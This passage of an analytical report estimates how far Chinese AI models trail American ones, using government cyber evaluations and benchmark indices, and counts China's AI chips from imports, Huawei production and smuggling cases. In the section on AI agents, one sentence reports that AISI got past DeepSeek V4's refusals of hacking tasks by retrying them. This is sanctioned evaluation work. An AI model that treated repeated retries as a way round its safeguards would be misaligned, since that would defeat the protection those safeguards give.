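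AISI estimated V4's lag at five months and CAISI at eight. The estimates differ because the institutes used different tests, and AISI looked only at hacking. Rounding may also contribute. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, V4's score on the short tasks fell between those of GPT-5, from August 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Matching V4 to Opus 4.5 gives a lag of five months, and matching it to GPT-5 gives more than eight.

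AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a few days before the press reported AISI's findings, and many readers concluded that the lag had vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* begins by declaring America's commanding lead "gone". K3 ranked first in Arena's test of front-end coding (building web pages), in which judges compare models' outputs directly. The judges preferred K3's work about 76% of the time, against roughly 58% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi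 K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind those two models.

A week later the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each. K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target machine, on an average of 20 flaws, and K3 reached it on none. In the simulated company network K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of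 ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert this into months, and the evidence would hardly have supported it. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, and because of how the model was hosted, the testers could run only some of their tests. Their overall hacking score for K3 was therefore based on ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than other models' scores. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off, so the versions available to the public would be much less helpful for an attack than the ones tested.

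scaling01 worked out K3's lag from two general indices, and the answers differ by months.

| Way of matching | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch AI's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest American models above and below | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Point between those two models | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Distance between trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

Agent tasks and short coding problems, both strengths of K3, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, whose weights are set by hand without adjusting for difficulty. Epoch AI's method estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how well it distinguishes models of similar ability. It also includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Of Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking or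 advanced mathematics.

scaling01 prefers Epoch's index as a measure of general ability, and for a state that wants to know how good a rival's developers are overall, that seems right. If the state cares about something narrower, such as whether foreign companies will adopt the rival's coding tools, Artificial Analysis may be the better guide. K3's score on Epoch's index was itself preliminary, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At the frontier's usual pace, that interval alone spans nearly four months.

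People who had used K3 gave similar answers. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, who wrote that in coding sessions K3 matched "the best public models from Q1 2026". In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi put it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six months. He added that the lag was shorter in months than before, but that "the months are denser now".

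### Three per cent or several months

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound far smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap between the two countries' top models had shrunk to about 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. China Daily, a state newspaper, doesn't explain what the percentages measure. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index had put the gap at 2.7% in March, which Caixin Global (2026) described as near parity.

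A 3% gap in scores can mean a lag of several months. On Epoch AI's index, K3 scored 155.5 and Fable 5, then the best released American model, scored 160. The gap of 4.5 points is only 2.8% of Fable 5's score, but it is nearly four months of progress, because the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The percentage is also arbitrary, because Epoch set its scale by fixing one model at 130 and another at 150, and zero on that scale has no meaning. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would be 7.5%, and the lag would still be nearly four months.

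Raw test scores also mislead, because they bunch up near 100%. On the SMT 2025 mathematics test in CAISI's table, V4 scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. The gap is three percentage points, but V4 failed four times as often, a difference of about 250 points on CAISI's scale.

Officials who need to know how long a rival's models will take to match today's best domestic models should ask for the gap in months, and preferably for a forecast too, because a gap given as "3%" doesn't show how much time they have. For example, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Epoch's index, about eleven months after its release, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen.

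Chinese experts also tend to measure the gap in months. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now behind by two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. This roughly matches CAISI's table, where V4 keeps up in mathematics and science but falls behind on puzzles and agent tasks. The two sides disagree more about which tests matter than about the scores.

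By late November American commentators were writing about a widening gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports scores of 65 for the United States and 47 for China on Artificial Analysis's index, a gap of 28%. China Daily had reported 3% seven weeks earlier. New American models may explain part of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its method, so the two percentages don't form a single series. Ahmed also cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind, and warns that the lag could reach nine.

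Two other estimates from around that time are so close to Epoch's that they may well be based on it and shouldn't count as separate confirmations. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months.

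These figures look less dramatic against the longer record. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. Some of that variation depends on when the lag is measured. It is shortest the day after a strong Chinese release, then grows by a month every month until the next one. An analyst who measures in July, just after K3, and again in November can report that the American lead collapsed and then recovered, even if both countries have kept to the same trends. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up or possibly winning.

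Even Epoch AI's own figures can support different estimates of the lag. In May, Epoch reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January, and by 8 points. If progress runs at 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be almost seven months. Unusually fast American progress early in the year could explain some of the difference, as could the rule for deciding when one model has matched another.

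### What the tests miss

All these lags run between release dates, so they leave out the time models spend in internal use before release. Mythos Preview was available to Anthropic's staff from 24 February 2026 and came out on 7 April. Those six weeks are a large fraction of a four- or five-month lag, and they cover only one side's delay before release.

Testing may also miss some of what a released model can do. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to find the best prompts or software for each one. The size of the effect varies from test to test. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token limits. But when AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each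 open model still matched the same closed models as before, so the token limit, at least, doesn't seem to drive AISI's result.

Anyone can keep training an open-weight model after its release, so if a government tests the original files in July, the results are a lower bound on the capabilities a hostile user could have by December.

It is harder to find out whether a developer trained on the tests. V4 scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench, while GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, scored 73% and 41%. V4's lower score on the private test may therefore only mean that PortBench is harder. V4 did worse on the tests DeepSeek left out of its report, but that would also happen if DeepSeek had merely picked its best results. Distillation may also raise a model's test scores by more than its usefulness in practice, and no benchmark separates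 the two.

A rival can look weaker than it is by not releasing its best model, or stronger by training its models to score well on the public benchmarks that foreign newspapers quote. Private tests are a good defence against inflated scores, but they don't help if the rival withholds its best model.

### How much of the testing AI agents do

Software already handles much of the routine work. CAISI ran its agent tests of V4 with Inspect, an open-source testing program whose built-in agent lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. That agent is part of the test setup and doesn't evaluate the model. The published evaluations from CAISI and AISI don't describe AI agents choosing the benchmarks, setting the weights or judging whether a score is credible. Human experts built AISI's simulated networks, and when V4 refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by trying again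 a few times. METR's experience suggests that making new private tests, the most valuable part of the work, still depends on people who are in short supply.

Running the tests is cheap by comparison. A full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4. The joint assessment of K3 came out seven days after the model, which is quick for a government. However, the assessment's overall score was based on one public benchmark.

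## Counting chips bought legally or made at home

Tests of released models show what a rival could do some months ago. The models it can train next depend partly on its stock of compute. Chips leave more records than models do, because they are sold and listed companies publish accounts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every AI chip that Chinese developers could use in 2026, and reaches about 2.8 million H100e. Legal imports and chips made in China account for 1.37 million of that, a little under half. The rest are smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, which have to be estimated by other methods.

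### From revenue to chips

To estimate imports, an analyst divides a seller's revenue from a product in one country by the product's price. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD have to publish their revenue, but they rarely break it down by chip or give prices.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The family includes the H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory. To convert the revenue into a number of chips, the analyst has to estimate a price from other sources. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that mainland dealers were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s in late October, about three times the price a year earlier. The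 earlier price was roughly $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server and the dealer's margin. If Nvidia charged $25,000 to $35,000 for the chip alone, it sold China about 70,000 to 95,000 H200s. The true number may be lower, because Nvidia did not disclose how much of the revenue came from the H200, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out.

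American export controls have made it easier to count the chips China bought legally. When Washington restricted Nvidia's A100 in October 2022, the company made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips. Washington restricted those a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, which it sold until April 2025. Because these chips were made specially for China, analysts don't have to guess what share of worldwide sales went there. Their estimate for the A100, which was sold worldwide, is much less certain.

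| Chip | Number sold to China | H100e per chip | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 0.66 | 22,000 |

These are ChinaTalk's figures, most of them from Epoch AI's data, rounded here because estimates like "197,789 A100s" suggest more precision than anyone has. They add up to about 463,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 395,000 to 570,000. ChinaTalk is more confident in this part of its count than in any other, which seems right because American companies keep the records and Beijing has little opportunity to distort them.

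### From wafers to finished chips

No foreign company's accounts record what China makes for itself, so analysts reconstruct output from the manufacturing steps. A factory prints circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon, and cuts it into dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. A packaging plant then mounts working dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. China's main AI chipmaker, Huawei, calls its chips Ascend. Its Ascend 910B uses one large die, and its 910C uses two dies and about eight stacks of HBM. For the 910C:

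working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

finished chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Suppose a factory devotes 20,000 wafers a month to Ascend dies, each wafer holds 80 dies and 40% of them work. In a year it makes 7.7 million working dies, enough for 3.8 million chips at two dies each. If Huawei can get only 2 million HBM stacks and each chip needs eight, it can finish only 250,000 chips, and a better yield wouldn't raise that number. The scarcest input limits output, so an analyst who counted only dies, however accurately, would overestimate output by a factor of fifteen.

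Memory seems to be the scarce input. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. It projected that China's main memory maker, CXMT, would produce only about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. It estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million with unlimited memory. Beijing's requests in trade talks also suggest that memory is the constraint, since it asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but not on chipmaking machines.

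Stockpiled parts make chip output harder to estimate. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in breach of export controls, so an estimate based only on SMIC's wafers would have put Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 far too low. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China between 2 December 2024, when Washington announced controls on it, and 31 December, when enforcement began. Patel and colleagues put the total stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips.

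The public estimates of Huawei's output differ by more than a factor of two.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, July 2025 | 200,000 | 400,000 (Huawei's reported target) | 600,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 507,000 | 805,000 | 1.31 million |
| ChinaTalk, 2026 | not split | not split | 1.25 million |

The Epoch AI figures come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), which relied on press reports. The higher estimates look more plausible. The same article mentions an estimate that TSMC shipped over 2 million Ascend dies to Huawei's shell companies, while the 600,000 chips in its account would use a million dies at most. Huawei could have stored the remaining dies, but it had enough memory to use many of them.

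ChinaTalk's estimate closely agrees with SemiAnalysis's but may not independently confirm it. ChinaTalk took its Huawei numbers from later Epoch AI data, which include 650,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis had expected 653,000 in 2025 alone, so the two figures may well share a source.

Other Chinese chipmakers add less than Huawei. ChinaTalk credits Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head with 470,000 chips, but they are slow, so together they equal only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon's 170,000 chips equal 44,000 H100e, and Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin add about 26,000 H100e each. With five smaller firms and Huawei's 701,000 H100e, the total is about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

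ChinaTalk calls this estimate fairly reliable because the numbers can come directly from company reports. That is true for the listed chipmakers, and others plan to list and will have to publish a prospectus. But Huawei, which makes 78% of the total, isn't listed. Language models that read Chinese filings could keep the smaller makers' figures current at little cost, but this would improve only the other 22% of the estimate.

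### What the H100e leaves out

The H100e measures only arithmetic capacity. A chip must read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, so memory speed often limits inference and leaves much of the arithmetic capacity unused. The H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as the H200 but has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's legal imports would come to 1.7 million H100e instead of 463,000. An analyst estimating how many users Chinese companies can serve should therefore use a different total from one estimating how large a model they can train.

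Training spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the connections between them matter too. According to the manufacturers' ratings cited by Blablová and Rahman, the 910C has 76% of the H100's arithmetic speed at 16-bit precision, 97% of its memory speed and 60% of its connection speed. In DeepSeek's own tests, it reached about 60% of the H100's performance. At that rate, ChinaTalk's figure of 650,000 910Cs would equal 390,000 H100e rather than 499,000, and the total for all Chinese makers would fall by 12%.

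Software widens the difference. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers describe as badly documented and prone to crashes. DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's, keeping the Ascends for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The Chinese company iFlytek reportedly used Chinese chips to train a model it released in January 2024. But in Epoch AI's data on 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware.

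ChinaTalk also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, though this probably matters little so far. If 5% failed every year, China would have lost about a fifth of its A100s after four years, which is only 12,000 H100e. The correction will grow as the larger purchases of 2024 and 2025 age.

A country's total chip count is a poor guide to the largest training run it can manage, because many companies share the chips. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but received 16,000. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

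### Beijing's own figure

China's National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy, put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, a total that outsiders can compare with their own estimates. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. The equivalent number of H100e depends on the precision of the calculations, because an H100 reaches 0.989 petaflops with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are shorter and less exact. The official total is therefore about 1.6 million H100e if the agency counted 16-bit calculations, and 0.8 million if it counted 8-bit ones.

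CCPIT's English summary, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), doesn't give the precision, but a Chinese story from the state news agency Xinhua, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026), specifies 16-bit. The figure is therefore 1.6 million, and someone who read only the English version could have halved it.

The official number fits ChinaTalk's count quite well, since it lies between the totals with and without smuggled chips. Legal imports and domestic chips add up to 1.37 million H100e, and ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips raises the total inside China to about 1.8 million.

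The official total rose surprisingly fast in late 2025, though, which makes the match less reassuring. In August 2025, Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) gave the total as 780,000 petaflops, without stating the precision. That was almost certainly a 16-bit figure as well, because Xinhua (2026) later reported 2.185 million petaflops at 16 bits for the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, which implies 789,000 a year earlier. The official stock thus doubled in the second half of 2025, a gain of about 820,000 H100e. By SemiAnalysis's numbers, Huawei's output for all of 2025 was equivalent to only about 550,000, and sales of the H20 had stopped in April. Operators may have switched on chips they had bought earlier, smugglers may have brought in more than outsiders think, or officials may have started counting machines they had previously missed.

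Official figures also differ. The director of the National Institute of Data Development put the total at 2.4 million petaflops for the end of June 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026), about 10% more than Xinhua's figure for the same date. The government's own monitoring platform covered only 857,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). If that figure is also 16-bit, nearly half of the headline total did not come from direct monitoring.

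Comparing successive annual reports is riskier still. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives 280,000 petaflops, but that figure covers all computing power, measured at 32-bit precision, so the apparent sixfold rise by the next edition does not measure growth in AI chips.

Beijing has reasons both to overstate and to understate the number. It likes to announce that China ranks second in the world, but it might prefer a low figure if Washington were deciding whether to tighten export controls.

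### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

One public forecast, made before the summer of 2026, was that China would acquire AI chips equal to 320,000 Nvidia B300s that year, excluding chips rented abroad, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit calculations per second as an H100, so the forecast is about 810,000 H100e, with an interval of 380,000 to 1.5 million. The last column of the table shows what was known by late November.

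| Source of chips | Share of forecast | Forecast, H100e | Known by late November, H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports of H200s | 60% | 485,000 | probably under 100,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 25% | 200,000 | 250,000 to 575,000, if a leaked capacity figure is right |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies | 15% | 120,000 | no reliable count |

Few of the H200s arrived. President Trump agreed to the sales in December 2025, but an American enforcement official told Congress in February that Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had begun but were "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the internet company Tencent each received about 10,000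 chips in August, and several other firms later received similar amounts. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

Beijing was the main obstacle to imports. Its planning agency approves each purchase individually and wants companies to use Chinese chips for inference. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that American records released by a House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Treating these licences as imports would have overstated deliveries by a factor of nine or more.

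Orders are also unreliable evidence of chip stocks. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, a less powerful product that American rules allow, at about $11,400 each. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* quotes a source who expects Nvidia to fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. Deliveries won't start until early 2027, according to RTTNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026), so the orders add nothing to the stock for 2026.

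About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November. They don't yet belong in a count of usable compute, and most of them couldn't run there. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* calculates that 500,000 of the chips would need about 625 megawatts, while all 47 of Hong Kong's data centres together have about 581. But the stockpile is larger, in H100 equivalents, than everything China had legally imported before, and Beijing could let it in by approving the imports.

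Huawei may have covered much of the shortfall. In the leaked transcript, Liang put Huawei's 2026 capacity at about 750,000 chips. That would equal 250,000 H100e if all were 910Bs and 575,000 if all were 910Cs. SemiAnalysis had expected no more than 300,000 910Cs without new supplies of foreign memory.

Leftover memory could explain the difference. If a 910B needs half as many HBM stacks as a 910C, Huawei's chips of 2024 and 2025 used eight or nine million of the 13 million stacks in SemiAnalysis's estimate. The rest would be enough for about 500,000 more 910Cs, unless other Chinese chipmakers took it or packaging plants wasted it. SemiAnalysis expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, so it presumably assumed that something else would use up the rest.

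If smuggling went as forecast, these figures put China's acquisitions for 2026 between 450,000 and 800,000 H100e. That range is inside the forecast's interval, and its top is close to the central estimate, even though the forecast's largest component was wrong by a factor of five or more. The official Chinese figures suggest faster growth. They rose by 600,000 to 820,000 H100e in the first half of the year alone, when almost no H200s had crossed the border. Some of that increase may be hardware from 2025 that operators were still installing, which the official total for 2026 would include but the forecast would not. If Beijing admitted the chips in Hong Kong before the end of December, the year's acquisitions would rise to between 1.05 and 1.4 million H100e, near the top of the forecast's interval.

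## Estimating smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers took about 452,000 H100e of chips into China and that Chinese companies rent about one million chips in other countries. Neither estimate is based on sellers' accounts or factory output. Smugglers conceal their shipments and cloud companies keep their customer lists private, so analysts see a few cases and have to estimate how many they have missed.

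### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate smuggled chips. Someone outside China diverts each smuggled chip from a legitimate supply chain, and someone then sells it to a user in China. Epoch therefore estimates the same total twice, once from known cases of diversion and once from the Chinese grey market.

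The diversion estimate starts with twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to 282,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that: servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and chips that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported (111,000). The other ten total about 30,000.

Epoch tried to exclude chips that never reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) describes how Alan Hao Hsu's shell company bought Nvidia chips for buyers in China and Hong Kong. Prosecutors said they had seized millions of dollars' worth and stopped about $100 million more from leaving the country. From this case, Epoch counts only the 1,776 chips that apparently arrived.

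Three corrections turn the alleged cases into an estimate of the whole flow. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, some diverted chips never reached China, and some smuggling never comes to light:

smuggled total = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, with a middle value of 106,000 H100e. For Megaspeed's missing chips, it assumes between none and all, with a middle value of 55,000. Adding 30,000 for the smaller cases gives a total of 191,000 H100e. Epoch's middle value for the accuracy of the reports is 80%, which reduces the total to 153,000. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the full total is four times that, or about 610,000.

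Epoch's diversion estimate is lower, with a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch draws each input at random many times (a Monte Carlo simulation) instead of using middle values, and allows for the possibility that chips in the smaller cases never arrived. The simple version is close enough to show how much the result depends on the detection rate.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled by the end of 2025 |
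| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch gives the upper end of its range for the detection rate as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. The median is about 25% in both, so the central estimate hardly changes, but the lowest plausible total does change. At a detection rate of 60% or more, the estimated total is smaller than the 282,000 H100e in alleged cases, because the discounts for error and non-arrival outweigh the allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch nevertheless writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, even though the interval for its final estimate starts at 290,000.

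### Why nobody knows the detection rate

Epoch bases its median partly on estimated detection rates for other crimes, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch considers these crimes a better guide than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That's a reasonable argument for a rate well above 10%, but it doesn't help choose between 25% and 60%.

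The number of known cases doesn't show how much smuggling there is, because a short list could mean either that there is little smuggling or that investigators are bad at finding it. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it and counting the tags in a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was about a fifth of the fish in the lake. Using this method on the chips found by journalists and by prosecutors would require the two groups to work independently and analysts to know when both had found the same chips. Journalists and prosecutors don't work independently, and Epoch can't tell how many of the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China in mid-2025 also appear in the Supermicro indictment.

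The estimate also depends heavily on one case. Without the Supermicro indictment, the same arithmetic at a 25% detection rate gives about 270,000 H100e instead of 610,000. A detection rate is most useful when an analyst has many cases of similar size. Here, a single undiscovered scheme as large as Supermicro's would involve more chips than the ten smaller cases combined.

A government's detection rate should be higher than the public's, since its investigators know about cases years before they announce them. American officials, for example, had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024 but took no public action against it until November 2026.

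### Counting sellers instead

The resale estimate multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters supplied most of the evidence. In mid-2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

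Epoch assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or about 120,000 chips in all. Epoch estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which brings the year's total to about 145,000. The sellers would have moved fewer than 8,000 chips at the bottom of both ranges and 1.8 million at the top.

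Epoch used a wider range for 2025, 20 to 200 sellers, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also raised the upper bound on sales per seller for April to July, when Washington had banned H20 exports to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in those months, almost $400 million of it through a company called Gate of the Era. The resale estimate for both years combined has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

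Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the extra weight on diversion, the median is closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging pulls the median up towards them.

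Epoch's averaging also narrows the interval, perhaps too much, because it treats errors in the two estimates as if they usually offset each other. But the estimates share several cases and rely heavily on the same newspapers, so both may be wrong in the same direction. An analyst who thought either estimate might be right, but didn't know which, would keep an interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

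### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Prosecutors allege in the Supermicro indictment, unsealed in March 2026, that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that many went on to China in unmarked boxes. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors quantified the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. That is a fifth of the purchases, or about 29,000 H100e, compared with 141,000 in Epoch's table. Epoch starts its range at half of the purchases because prosecutors also allege that the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China.

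The accused also had a way to fool inspectors. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that a broker, Ting-Wei Sun, helped set up dummy servers before an American official visited in December 2025. Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial numbers, then stuck them on the dummies. An estimate based on inspections would have counted thousands of servers as in storage when they were already in China.

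Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. His co-defendant Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The third defendant, a sales manager, is a fugitive. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro, which denies knowing about the scheme, and Alibaba denies receiving the servers. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as unproven in court. Sun's plea is good evidence of a scheme, but it doesn't show how many servers reached China.

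The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled, but some or all of them may have been in transit or in storage. An October 2025 letter on Senator Cotton's website cites a report that American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

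In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later, according to Raj's *Explained*. On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology. A scandal over personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive had already drawn attention to the case. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but hasn't charged the company, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

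Megaspeed also rented many of its chips to Alibaba. Chips that stayed in Malaysia count as rented compute, and chips that went to China count as smuggled. An analyst who treated all 136,000 chips as rented and the missing 50,000 as smuggled would count the 50,000 twice.

### Three estimates with common sources

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers and re-export some of them.

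| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The chip counts and the CNAS conversion to H100e are Epoch's calculations.

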